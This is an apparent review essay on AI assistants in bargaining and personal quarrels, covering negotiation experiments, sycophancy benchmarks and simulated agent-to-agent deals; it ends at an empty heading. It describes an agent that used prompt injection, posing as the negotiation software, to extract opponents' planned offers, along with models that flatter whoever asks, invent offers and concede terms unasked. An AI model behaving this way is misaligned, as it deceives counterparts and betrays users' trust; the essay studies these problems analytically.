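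People who got worse deals didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave the Opus deals an average of 4.05 and the Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Someone who can't tell that their assistant is weak won't replace it. This slows the race to adopt better assistants, but leaves that person paying more.

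Project Deal had no market without AI, so it measures the effect of having a better model, not of having an assistant. The employees were also volunteers trading with colleagues, and Anthropic was testing its own products. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a simulation with a result in the same direction, in which AI buyers paid around 2 percent more when they were weaker than the seller's agent.

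A good model may not be enough if its user gives it poor instructions, but the evidence conflicts. Anthropic found that employees who asked for aggressive bargaining didn't sell more items or pay lower prices. Their items sold for about $6 more, mainly because they had set higher asking prices. In contrast, *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2025) found that results depended heavily on who had written the agents' instructions. People wrote instructions for agents on both the buying and selling sides, and results varied at least as much as when people bargained directly. The abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025) calls this skill "machine fluency", the ability to get an agent to pursue what its user wants.

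This might be because the agents got their instructions in different ways. Participants in *Agentic Interactions* wrote their own, while Claude interviewed Anthropic's employees and the project turned their answers into instructions. The interviews could have reduced the effect of differences in how well people explain themselves. If so, a short interview at the start could protect less skilled users, although it wouldn't help those with a weaker model.

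A negotiator's style can also affect how satisfied the other person is. At a Program on Negotiation (2025) summit, Michelle Vaccaro presented preliminary results from people who negotiated with either a human or a chatbot. Telling the chatbot to be warm made its counterparts more satisfied but got it worse terms, and telling it to be dominant did the reverse. A chatbot told to be both warm and dominant got better terms and more satisfied counterparts than one given neither instruction.

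### Executives with AI on one side or both

The study closest to the adoption game is by Yadvinder Singh Rana, a professor of cross-cultural negotiation. It involved 120 senior executives in simulated business deals and compared pairs in which neither side, one side or both sides had a large language model. The executives used it mainly to prepare. They had two and a half hours of training in how to use the model for negotiation and an hour to analyse their position, rehearse and think up possible deals. The talks lasted 35 minutes, with one three-minute break to consult the AI again.

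When only the buyer had AI, the buyer did 48.2 percent better than the seller. When only the seller had it, the seller did 40.6 percent better than the buyer. When both had it, their joint gain was 84.4 percent higher than that of pairs with no AI, and the two sides' gains differed by only 2.2 percent.

The first two figures compare people with their opponents, not with people in the same role who had no help. If both sides' gains are on the same scale, a 48.2 percent advantage means a split of about 60 to 40. That split doesn't show whether the unassisted seller lost anything. The table works through two possibilities, setting the joint gain without AI at 100 and ignoring the small gap between buyer and seller in the last row.

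| Who has AI | Buyer and seller, if AI on one side adds nothing to the joint gain | Buyer and seller, if AI on one side adds as much as AI on both |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
| Buyer only | 60 and 40 | 110 and 74 |
| Both | 92 and 92 | 92 and 92 |

In the middle column, the seller loses 10 when the buyer gets AI. In the right-hand column, the seller gains 24, because the buyer's AI finds better deals for both. In both columns, each party does best by adopting AI whatever the other does, and both end up much better off than they started.

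But a rise of 84.4 percent is very large. It is possible only if the executives without AI left at least 46 percent of the available value unclaimed, even though they were experienced negotiators. The sample of 60 pairs is also small for comparing four conditions, at about 15 pairs each if they were equal in size. And if only the executives with AI received the training, some of the benefit may have come from spending two and a half hours thinking about negotiation.

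Rana's theory is that AI lets each side explore possible deals before they meet, so they can find a good one without first building trust or revealing much. In *Why AI Gives Negotiators 48% Better Outcomes (Even Without Trust)*, an episode of the podcast AI meets Negotiation Expertise, Rana says the theory needs more work and that pairs with AI on both sides exchanged less information. But *The Future of Negotiation*, another episode, reports in one place that information sharing fell and in a summary that it rose by 28.7 percent. If it rose, no new theory is needed to explain the better deals, because people who tell each other more can find more trades.

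According to Rana, there was also less deception when each party knew the other was using AI. That would be evidence against a manipulation race, but it needs confirmation from someone with less at stake. Rana advises sales and procurement teams, builds AI tools to prepare them for negotiations, and promotes the website negoai.ai in the podcast. The results would help sell such tools, though that doesn't make the results wrong.

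### Creating value and dividing it

The data fit the harmful race best when price is the only issue. In Project Deal, sellers with the better model got $2.68 more per item, and buyers with it paid $2.45 less. If both sides replace Haiku with Opus, the expected price therefore changes by only 23 cents. Suppose the better model costs $20 a month. Someone who buys ten items a month saves $24.50 by upgrading before the sellers do, which more than covers the fee. Once the sellers upgrade too, prices return to roughly where they were, but everyone is paying $20 more a month. The New Jersey unions and employers were in the same position with their lawyers, though the lawyers cost far more.

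Opus users made two more deals per person than Haiku users in the same mixed markets. This comparison can't show whether Opus created value by finding buyers for things that would otherwise have gone unsold, or only took sales from Haiku users by reaching the buyers first.

Even when the sum to divide is fixed, both sides lose if they fail to agree. In the Osaka experiment, 8.5 percent of the bargains between two people left both sides with nothing. This happened in 1.9 percent of cases when one of the bargainers was an AI, and in none when the AI's earnings might go to a person. An assistant that prevented a few breakdowns could pay for itself without finding any clever trades. However, the people in these bargains faced an AI that acted alone, and two AI delegates that were slow to concede might deadlock more often.

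Assistants can contribute more when the parties bargain over several things that they value differently. Rana's result and the delegate games both point to a helpful race, though Rana's effect is surprisingly large and the evidence from the games is statistically fragile. Joint gains rose by 84 percent in Rana's experiment and by about 16 percent in the delegate games. Preparation may explain some of the difference, since Rana's executives had an hour with the AI before they met, while the chip traders had a minute for each offer.

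If players without a delegate in the delegate games really did as well as those who used one, a person could get the better offers while leaving the delegating to others. The danger would then be that too few people use delegates rather than too many, a possibility that neither version of the race covers.

These experiments are less informative about escalation. The chip traders could propose and respond to trades but couldn't hold an open conversation, and the players in Godazgar and colleagues' experiment divided points on a grid, so nobody in either experiment could send an insult or misread a polite refusal. The agents in Project Deal wrote freely, but they traded in a friendly market among colleagues who each had $100 to spend.

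Many real negotiations also shift between creating value and dividing it. Urmi and Baten (2026), in *Strategic Adaptation Under Contextual Change*, had 50 pairs negotiate the salary, bonus, stock options and holidays in a job offer without AI help. Halfway through, one person in each pair privately learned that they had a better alternative if the talks failed. The share of positional behaviour, such as insisting on one's own demands, then rose by ten percentage points. People who shifted further in that direction reported less rapport, even after the researchers adjusted for how good a deal they got.

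Every pair received the news, so some of the change may be due to the approaching deadline. But assistants could make such moments more common. While the landlord and the tenant are working out a two-year lease that suits them both, the tenant's assistant can search the listings and find a similar flat for $1,950. The tenant then has a stronger case for a lower rent and less reason to keep discussing the lease.

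## Experiments on AI advice about a personal conflict

A negotiation gives both people a reason to settle, because without a deal neither gains anything. After a quarrel, somebody has to apologise or offer something first, which is easier for a person who suspects they were partly wrong. An assistant that removes this suspicion could prolong a quarrel even if nobody involved is hostile.

Suppose Nora misses her sister Kate's birthday dinner because of work, cancelling an hour before it starts, and Kate complains about her in the family group chat. That night, each sister describes the quarrel to her own assistant. Nora leaves out that she also cancelled last year, and Kate leaves out the group chat. Nora's assistant tells her she had no choice, and Kate's assistant tells her anyone would feel hurt. Each sister had been thinking of apologising for her own part, but now decides to wait for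 the other to apologise first. After a week of silence, each concludes that her sister doesn't care.

The quarrel goes this way only if the assistants affirm whoever is asking, the affirmation makes people less willing to reconcile, and one sister's coldness makes the other colder. Researchers have good evidence about the assistants' replies and mixed evidence about how those replies affect a single user.

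### Telling both people they are right

On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was at fault. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used these posts to test AI models for sycophancy, the tendency to affirm users beyond what the facts warrant. The researchers had GPT-4o retell 1,591 posts whose writers the forum had cleared, this time from the viewpoint of the other person, who had behaved badly. They then gave the two versions separately to 11 models, which had to say only whether the narrator was at fault. A model that cleared both narrators was siding with whoever told the story.

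In one pair of stories, a daughter refused to help her mother, who had told her "you know nothing". In the mother's version, she said this during an argument about birth control and also called her daughter "young and stupid". Google's Gemini blamed the mother in both versions. GPT-4o cleared whichever of them told the story.

On average, the models cleared both narrators in 48 percent of pairs. The four proprietary models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, averaged 23 percent, while the seven models that anyone can download averaged 62 percent.

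When a model clears both the daughter and the mother, it agrees with the forum about the daughter, and its mistake is to excuse the mother. The test also covers only conflicts in which the forum picked a clear side, and the models couldn't answer that both people shared the blame, as Nora and Kate do. A low score isn't always a good sign, because a model that blamed every narrator would score zero. A model that tossed a coin would clear both people in 25 percent of pairs.

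The models also answered freely, because people rarely ask an assistant for a one-word verdict. In 76 percent of pairs, the models accepted both narrators' framing of the conflict. GPT-5 declared both people blameless in only 22 percent of pairs but accepted both framings in 81 percent. An assistant could therefore avoid declaring Kate blameless and still base its advice on her claim that Nora puts work before family.

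The figures for free replies are less reliable because GPT-4o did the scoring. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, had two people check 100 replies to writers whom the forum had blamed. One reader thought 31 of the replies accepted the writer's framing and the other thought 36 did, while GPT-4o counted 53. *FIGS* (2026) also objects that these scores for single replies count warmth as sycophancy. The paired verdicts avoid both problems because a computer only has to count the answers.

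### An audit of the retold stories

The paired test depends on GPT-4o retelling each story accurately. If the retelling omits the worst thing the narrator did and a model finds the narrator not at fault, that verdict may be fair given the facts the model received.

In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang (2026) found that 52 percent of the retold posts had lost important details. Using only the faithful retellings lowered the measured rate of sycophancy by 13 percentage points. Applying the same correction to the average for all 11 models would lower it from 48 to 35 percent. That is only a rough estimate, because the audit was a five-week course project centred on DeepSeek's models. Wang also varied the prompts and concluded that some of the sycophancy was real, especially where the model was already uncertain.

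The lost details matter less for predicting what happens in a quarrel. Nora also left out the worst fact about herself, and her assistant had no way to know it. Two people who each tell a selective story could both get a favourable answer from an impartial assistant. Making assistants less sycophantic would therefore solve only part of the problem. The assistant would also have to ask how the other person would describe what happened.

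### How newer models score

Klem and Peters repeated the paired test in spring 2026 with 1,000 of the same pairs and four newer models. They tested each model through both its developer interface and its public app or website. The table shows how often each model cleared both people.

| Model | Programming interface | Consumer app or website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
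| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

*ELEPHANT* mostly used programming interfaces, so the middle column is the fairer comparison with its results. It shows no general improvement. Gemini and OpenAI's model scored slightly lower than their predecessors (15 and 22 percent), but Claude rose from 15 to 22 percent and DeepSeek from 65 to 82.

The right-hand column is a better guide to what Nora and Kate would experience. ChatGPT cleared both people more than twice as often in its consumer version as through the programming interface. Companies may give their apps extra instructions to be warm and supportive, which could explain the difference, but Klem and Peters couldn't test this. DeepSeek cleared both people less often in its app than through the programming interface. Random variation is unlikely to explain much of the pattern, because the researchers submitted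 every pair to each app three times and got the same result all three times in 91 percent of cases.

These scores may still be too high, since the retold posts come from the set that Wang audited. Klem and Peters also kept the models' step-by-step reasoning off or low wherever they could control it. In Wang's project, DeepSeek's reasoning model cleared both people in 49 percent of pairs, compared with 66 percent for a model without step-by-step reasoning. Someone who turns on a slower reasoning mode may therefore get a more even-handed answer.

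### Why assistants side with their users

Developers usually train a model first to predict text, then to imitate example conversations, and finally to produce replies that people prefer. Many researchers blame sycophancy on this last stage. *ELEPHANT* found some support for this in advice from three sets of preference data, where the preferred replies validated the user 38 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for the rejected ones.

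But Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training and found that most of the sycophancy appeared before the preference stage. On a score based on *ELEPHANT*'s free replies, the models started at 41 to 53 percent. After training on example conversations, they scored 74 to 84 percent, and the preference stage then changed their scores by no more than 4 points. If the large commercial models develop the same way, companies would have to change the example conversations as well as the ratings to reduce sycophancy.

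### What affirmation does to one person

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 people in total, on how affirmation affects the person who receives it. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from r/AmITheAsshole in which the forum had blamed the writer, then read an AI reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. The AI was set up either to endorse their actions about as often as commercial models do, or not to.

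Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table compares people whose AI affirmed them with people whose AI didn't.

| Experiment | People | Sense of being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher (2.04 points) | 28% lower (1.45 points) |
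| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher (1.53 points) | 21% lower (1.03 points) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher (1.04 points) | 10% lower (0.49 points) |

The live chat is the best guide to a quarrel like Nora and Kate's, and it produced the smallest effects. People know far more about their own conflicts than about an imagined one, so a chatbot's opinion probably influences them less. In their 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues also say they deliberately sought out ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes, to leave room for people to change their minds and to avoid distressing them. In a bitter divorce, the effect could be weaker because both people's views are already fixed, or stronger because each wants an ally.

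The letters that participants wrote to the other person are closer to behaviour than their ratings of willingness, which only measure intent. In their letters, 75 percent of those who got the disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who got the affirming reply. This analysis was exploratory, but the difference is large.

One possible reason is that the affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. The young adults whom Wan and Hwang interviewed often turned to AI for that point of view. A sycophantic assistant may leave it out without their noticing, since participants in the experiments often described the affirming AI as "objective" or "fair". Labelling the reply as AI-written did not reduce its influence on people's judgement of the conflict, although people who believed it came from an AI trusted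 it less than people who believed it came from a human.

### A study that found no extra blame

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, got a different result from an experiment with 1,099 people. After a single conversation about a conflict scenario, people who had talked to a sycophantic AI didn't blame the other person more than those who had talked to a neutral AI did, and they were no worse at taking the other person's perspective. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, but they report this result only in a footnote, without an effect size.

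In the live chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues, willingness to repair fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation, judging by the margin of error. An experiment with 1,099 people would be very likely to detect an effect of that size, so differences in design are a better explanation for the differing results than chance.

One difference between the studies is the comparison condition. Cheng and colleagues compared the sycophantic AI with one that disapproved of what the user had done, while Ibrahim and colleagues compared it with one that presented several perspectives and took no side. Suppose people rate their willingness to apologise at 4.9 after criticism, 4.5 after a neutral reply and 4.4 after affirmation. The rating after affirmation would be 0.5 points lower than after criticism, but only 0.1 points lower than after a neutral reply. Most of the gap between affirmation and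 criticism would then come from criticism making people more willing to apologise.

Some evidence supports this explanation. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group because people often took neutral replies as approval. If Nora's assistant calmly lists several points of view, she may come away as sure of herself as if it had praised her. The sisters' conflict could then stay unresolved even if their assistants never flatter them. But Cheng and colleagues also had no group that received no advice. If Nora would otherwise have asked nobody, or a friend who always agrees with her, the assistant may not have made her any less likely to apologise.

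The two teams also measured different things. A person can feel more justified, and less inclined to apologise, without thinking any worse of the other person. Nora, for example, may believe both that she had to work and that Kate had every right to be upset. Cheng and colleagues used "sycophantic" to mean endorsing what the user had done, while Ibrahim and colleagues used it to mean affirming the user's views and reasoning. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 106 experts for *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* and found that 94 percent thought sycophancy was a significant problem, but the experts disagreed about which behaviours counted, particularly softened criticism and a reassuring tone.

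The experiments suggest that people are less willing to make up with the other person after an assistant affirms them than after it tells them they were wrong. There is no good evidence yet that affirmation also makes them more hostile to that person.

### Fewer conversations, not angrier ones

An assistant might also prolong a quarrel by making people feel less need to talk to each other. Ibrahim and colleagues had 592 people discuss a personal situation with a sycophantic or neutral AI, then asked about a conversation they might have with someone close to them. People who had used the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to make that person understand them, and were more likely to feel that they had already talked about the matter enough. Both effects were small (0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations), and they were larger when the other person was a friend or relative than when it was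 a romantic partner.

They were thinking of someone they would normally ask for advice, not someone they had quarrelled with. Still, if the effect on Nora were similar, she would feel finished with the subject before Kate had heard any of her side.

In a longer experiment, people discussed personal matters with an AI 12 times over three weeks. Those who used the sycophantic AI were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). They didn't spend less time with other people.

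Even so, when 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI without knowing which was which, 55 percent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best. Nora and Kate might both pick an assistant that makes it harder for them to reconcile because it's pleasant to talk to.

### When both people wait for an apology

A small effect on each person can add up when a quarrel has two sides. Suppose Nora and Kate decide independently whether to make the first conciliatory move, each with probability *p*. The chance that at least one of them does so is

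1 − (1 − *p*)².

If *p* is 0.5, at least one person moves 75 percent of the time. The table shows how that changes if an affirming assistant cuts its user's probability of moving by 10 or 28 percent. Willingness to repair fell by 10 percent in the live chat and by 28 percent in the first imagined-conflict experiment.

| Probability for a person with an affirming assistant | Neither has one | One has one | Both have one |
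|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 75% | 72.5% | 70% |
| 0.36 | 75% | 68% | 59% |

In the second row, the chance that neither person apologises rises from 25 to 41 percent. This increase is a calculation, not an experimental finding. Ratings aren't probabilities, so a drop in willingness from 4.9 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale doesn't necessarily make someone 10 percent less likely to apologise. The drops are also measured relative to people whose AI disapproved, while the 75 percent represents two people with no assistant.

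The example also gives the sisters only one chance. If they had a new chance every week, then after three weeks neither would have made a move in 1.6 percent of cases without assistants and in 6.9 percent with them, using the lower probability. Under these assumptions, the assistants mostly delay the apology. They would do more lasting damage if each silent week made a later move less likely.

A single frank assistant could make up for a flattering one, because only one person has to go first. If Kate's assistant raises her probability of going first to 0.6 while Nora's lowers hers to 0.36, at least one of them goes first 74 percent of the time, almost as often as with no assistants. Researchers have tried several ways to make models less partial, with mixed results, but a remedy that reached only one of the two people could still help both.

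None of the studies by Cheng, Ibrahim and their colleagues gave both people in the same real conflict their own assistant, so they can't show escalation, although some couples have described something like it to journalists. To test for it, researchers would have to recruit pairs who are in a dispute, such as flatmates or siblings, and randomly give an assistant to neither person, one or both. They would then have to follow the messages in both directions and see whether the pair made up.

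In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, half of the people whom the AI had affirmed wrote a letter without apologising or admitting fault. The experiments ended with the letters, and nobody on the other side replied. If Nora sent Kate such a letter, Kate might call her to argue and end up laughing about it, or she might paste it into her own assistant and ask whether it counts as an apology.

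## Simulated negotiations between two AI agents

An experiment on real sisters would make it hard to tell the assistants' habits from the sisters' own. Many researchers therefore leave people out and let two AI agents bargain from written instructions. Each agent is a delegate for a user who exists only as a paragraph in its prompt, which states what the user wants and the worst terms they would accept. No person edits a draft or vetoes a deal. Researchers can run the same negotiation a hundred times and change one thing, such as the model or how much one side knows. These studies cover only two-sided assistance, and nearly all are about bargaining rather than quarrels.

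### A tournament of written instructions

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition at MIT in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators. Entrants practised on the sale of a used lamp, then submitted an agent for a task they hadn't seen, the sale of a table. After getting their results, they revised their instructions for the final, where every agent negotiated twice with every other agent over the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The chair negotiation covered only price, while the rental and job contracts each had several terms that the two sides valued differently. The whole competition produced 180,098 negotiations.

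GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and sympathy) and for dominance (firmness and self-interest). The same instructions could score high on both.

On average, warm agents reached deals more often, earned more for their own side, created more joint gain in the rental and job talks, and left their counterparts more satisfied. The counterparts were also AI agents, so "satisfied" means that a model gave a high rating. These ratings correlated only moderately with human ones (0.58). Dominant agents claimed more of the value in the chair sale, but more of their talks ended in deadlock.

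Among rental and job talks that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones, the reverse of the overall result, and dominant agents earned more than submissive ones. Warmth helped overall because it prevented breakdowns. Suppose the landlord's warm agent settles 95 percent of the time and gets $90 of the $200 joint gain, an average of $85.50 a month. A tougher agent gets $110 but settles only 75 percent of the time, an average of $82.50. The tougher agent lowers the tenant's average much more, from $104.50 to $67.50. If it settled 80 percent of the time, it would be better for the landlord but still worse for the tenant.

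Entrants chose how warm to make their agents, so skilled prompt writers may have preferred warm ones. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) proposes a cleaner test, in which researchers set an agent's warmth and dominance themselves and vary them in small steps.

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an entrant called "The Art of the Deal", which was told that only winning mattered. Other agents routinely walked away from it, so it claimed little value. It is unclear whether they reacted to rudeness or to bad offers, because an agent that demands nearly everything gives the other side little reason to agree, however politely it asks.

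Agents in this competition could be warm in manner while pursuing their own gain. "Therapist 2.0", another successful entrant, was instructed to build rapport as a therapist would, then use whatever it learned to get "every drop of value" out of the deal. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Dylan Walsh reports that Jared Curhan, one of the organisers, says warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and will keep negotiating anyway.

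### Getting secrets out of an AI agent

One of the agents that claimed the most value used prompt injection, hiding an instruction in text that another AI will read. Its message looked like a command from the software running the negotiation and got opposing agents to disclose the offers they were planning to make. When they later offered less than they had disclosed, the agent pushed back. A person would probably have found the request odd, but language models are trained to follow instructions, and many of these agents treated their opponent's text as an instruction.

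The agent ranked in the bottom 12 percent for counterpart satisfaction, which hurt its overall result because the competition scored agents on the impression they left as well as on the value they claimed. Someone selling a used car to a stranger would not be penalized for leaving a bad impression.

The agent that earned the most points in the rental and job talks prepared by working through its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before it made an offer. It was instructed to do this and to keep the reasoning hidden. It also ranked in the 99th percentile for joint gain and second among the agents for counterpart satisfaction, so an agent can hide its plans and still find trades that suit both sides.

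### Agents that ignore bargaining power

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared AI agents with people who had negotiated the price of a house in an earlier experiment. The seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. The researchers tested four small OpenAI models: GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, and GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini, from 2025. Each model played both sides in 100 negotiations.

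When people negotiated, the median price was $230,000, halfway between the buyer's and seller's limits. With GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, it was $225,000, the seller's limit, so the seller gained nothing. The AI buyers' offers centred on that limit, and several of the models playing the seller revealed it early despite instructions not to.

Shah and colleagues then varied the alternatives and the time available to one or both sides. A buyer with another house to view and no deadline should be able to hold out for a lower price. With o4-mini, the median price was higher when the buyer was in the strong position ($235,000) than when the seller was ($226,300), the reverse of the expected result. GPT-4o-mini settled on $225,000 in all six versions. An assistant that behaved this way would give a tenant the same advice whether he had three other flats to choose from or none.

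Shah and colleagues conclude that better models don't negotiate better, but they tested only four small models from one company, which isn't enough to establish that. Larger and newer models have since done much better on some measures.

### Knowing the other side's priorities

In car-buying simulations by Cosentino and colleagues, agents gained little from knowing about the other party, although such knowledge should help an agent more than a fixed opening figure does. The results also suggest why the gain was small. The simulations used two open models from early 2025, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1. The agents negotiated ten terms, including price, colour, warranty and delivery date. In some runs, one agent received a ranked list of the other side's priorities.

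Buyers averaged 0.65 and sellers 0.45 when neither had a list, on a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is the best possible deal. When only the seller had one, the buyer's score rose to 0.72 and the seller's fell to 0.40, because the sellers used the list to please the buyer. A landlord's agent that learns the tenant badly wants a parking space could offer it in return for a higher rent, but an agent that behaved like these sellers would offer the space without asking for more rent.

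Cosentino and colleagues tried to correct this by making both agents name something to concede and something to ask for before every offer. The deals didn't become more efficient. When both sides had lists, the failure rate rose from 13 to 20 percent, although that could be chance with 100 runs in each condition.

Qian and colleagues found a similar readiness to concede when they had language models play the chip-trading game. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, created about as much value as people did, but by making cautious, generous offers that others rarely refused. People took more risks and paid more attention to fairness. A person who expects their assistant to bargain as they would may therefore be wrong, even when the result looks normal.

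With these models, buyers did better when the seller's agent knew what the buyer cared about, but agents that revealed a limit or a planned offer often did worse as a result.

### Private information and delay

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), a buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment. Only the buyer knew whether customers would want about 80 units or about 40. A buyer who expected high demand had reason to hide this, because the seller might accept a lower payment if it believed demand was low. Economic theory predicts that fully rational bargainers would still agree after an average of 1.25 rounds.

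The researchers ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models. The table shows the results of the main test, in which each model bargained against itself.

| Models | Average rounds | Share of the possible joint gain | Deals that lose money for one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, all from 2025) | 3.25 | 98.9% | 0.0% |
| Middle (GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-32B, all from 2025) | 2.93 | 96.4% | 0.6% |
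| Weakest (GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, from 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025) | 2.75 | 91.0% | 19.2% |

The last column is the most worrying for anyone with an old or free assistant. Each unit cost the seller $30 to make, so a seller who agreed to supply 80 units, which cost $2,400, for $2,300 would lose $100. Every agent had instructions to refuse such deals, but the weakest models still accepted them in almost a fifth of negotiations, while the strongest never did. A simple calculation before signing would catch these errors.

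The stronger models took more rounds because they kept making and rejecting proposals until they found a good one. To measure the possible loss from this delay, Liang and Xu reduced a deal's value with every round. If both sides lose 10 percent a round, a deal worth $100 in the first round is worth $81 in the third. At that rate, the agents kept about 75 percent of the possible joint gain, compared with 97.5 percent in theory.

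But two agents can finish three rounds in seconds, and Liang and Xu describe the calculation as a stress test. Delay matters more if people have to approve each message. A landlord and tenant who both check their phones in the evening would need days for the same exchange.

The two sides' shares of the gain depended mostly on how patient each agent was told it was. Liang and Xu point out that a user can choose this setting freely. A tenant who has to move by Friday can tell his assistant that there is no hurry, much as a firm in Kolumbus and Nisan's model can report a false cost to its own agent. In the main experiment, however, each agent was also given the other's setting and had no reason to doubt it, whereas a real landlord would have to rely on what the tenant's assistant said.

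Two copies of the same model didn't always split the gain evenly. The buyer's average share was 40 percent with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen. Qwen also favoured buyers in Cosentino and colleagues' car sales. OpenAI's models were less consistent, since the small ones that Shah and colleagues tested favoured the buyer of the house. With GPT-5-mini, the buyer's share rose from 42 to 51 percent when the agents could exchange only numbers and not written messages. A landlord and tenant who agree to use the same product therefore can't assume that it will treat them equally, or predict from another negotiation which of them it will favour.

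### Unequal agents and unwanted concessions

The concern about unequal help in Project Deal also arises when shops use agents. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2025) simulated sales in which both the customer and the merchant had authorised an AI to close the deal. Some models got much better deals for their users than others. Agents also overspent or accepted unreasonable terms, which could cost either side money.

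Using a stronger model doesn't reliably get a buyer or seller a larger share of the gain. When Liang and Xu replaced the buyer's GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini, against the same seller, the buyer's share fell only from 37.9 to 35.2 percent. Qwen3-Max, one of the strongest models in the study, kept 27 percent of the gain when it sold to other companies' models, while Gemini 3 Pro kept 48 percent. General ability did help agents find good deals.

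There are still few results on the models of late 2026. Yale University has announced an analysis of 15,000 negotiations among five leading models without naming the models or the winner, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026).

Instructions matter too, though researchers disagree about how much. Liang and Xu describe the experiment by Imas, Lee and Misra as evidence that delegated bargaining can amplify differences between the people who write the prompts, even when everyone has the same model. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a follow-up to Project Deal, employees in six offices each gave away a book, and their agents traded on their behalf. When Anthropic re-ran the markets dozens of times with different models and instructions, the choice of model affected the negotiations more than the instructions did.

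As in Project Deal, Claude learned what people wanted from a short chat. This may be why the results differ, but a chat also has limits. When an agent had to guess which of two books its user would prefer, it was right 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Anthropic concluded that missing information about people limited the market more than poor trading did. In the earlier Anthropic market, one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

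Agents may also make concessions out of consideration for others. 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese news report based on a story in the *Financial Times*, reports that some of the more cooperative agents in the book swap deliberately accepted books their users had ranked lower so that everyone would get one. Agents told to be ruthless did slightly better for their users. Generosity may suit a book swap among colleagues, but a tenant would expect his assistant to ask him before agreeing to a higher rent for the landlord's sake.

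### Evidence for a manipulation race

A manipulation race can start only if a trick works, the other side responds, and the response prompts something worse. The MIT competition provides evidence only for the first part of this sequence. Prompt injection worked, at least in value claimed, and some other entrants had told their agents to protect private reasoning. But entrants submitted their final instructions only once, so nobody could study the agent that used injection and add a defence, and its author couldn't look for a way around one.

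The competition also took place in February 2025, and newer models may resist such messages better. The main experiments on newer models measured how agents bargain under ordinary instructions and did not test deliberate attacks. AI companies seem to expect the problem. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic is considering how wary its agents should be of AI counterparts, and wants them to be sceptical but not paranoid.

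There is less evidence that ordinary bluffing pays. Shah and colleagues found that o4-mini invented an alternative offer in 7 percent of its negotiations over the house, compared with 3 percent for people. The best evidence on the results of bluffing comes from *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which covers 11,200 negotiations across seven games with eight models from 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8 Flash. An AI judge looked for false claims, invented urgency and offers of terms that weren't up for negotiation. The correlation between an agent's misconduct and its payoff was close to zero.

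Many of the false statements the judge found were mistakes, such as misstating the other side's last offer, so it makes sense that they didn't help. Skilful lying might work better. But current evidence suggests that assistants have more to gain from extracting secrets than from lying, so a race between them is more likely to start over secrets.

It is unclear whether warm agents can do well against exploitative ones. Vaccaro and colleagues compared each agent's warmth with its results against all opponents, but not specifically against those that used tricks. Warm agents earned less than cold ones when they reached a deal, which suggests that a determined opponent could take advantage of them. The MIT agents also couldn't punish such an opponent later, because they had no memory of earlier negotiations. In Robert Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma tournaments, the "nice" strategies that did well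 could retaliate in the next round. Friendly agents can also act in bad faith, as "Therapist 2.0" did.

Defence can also prevent a better deal. If the landlord's and tenant's assistants both treat every question as a trick, they will miss the gain from a two-year lease, even if neither has ever tried one. A better defence would be for each assistant to keep private the worst terms its user would accept, ignore any instructions in the other side's messages, and talk freely about what its user cares about.

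### What happens when a user is there

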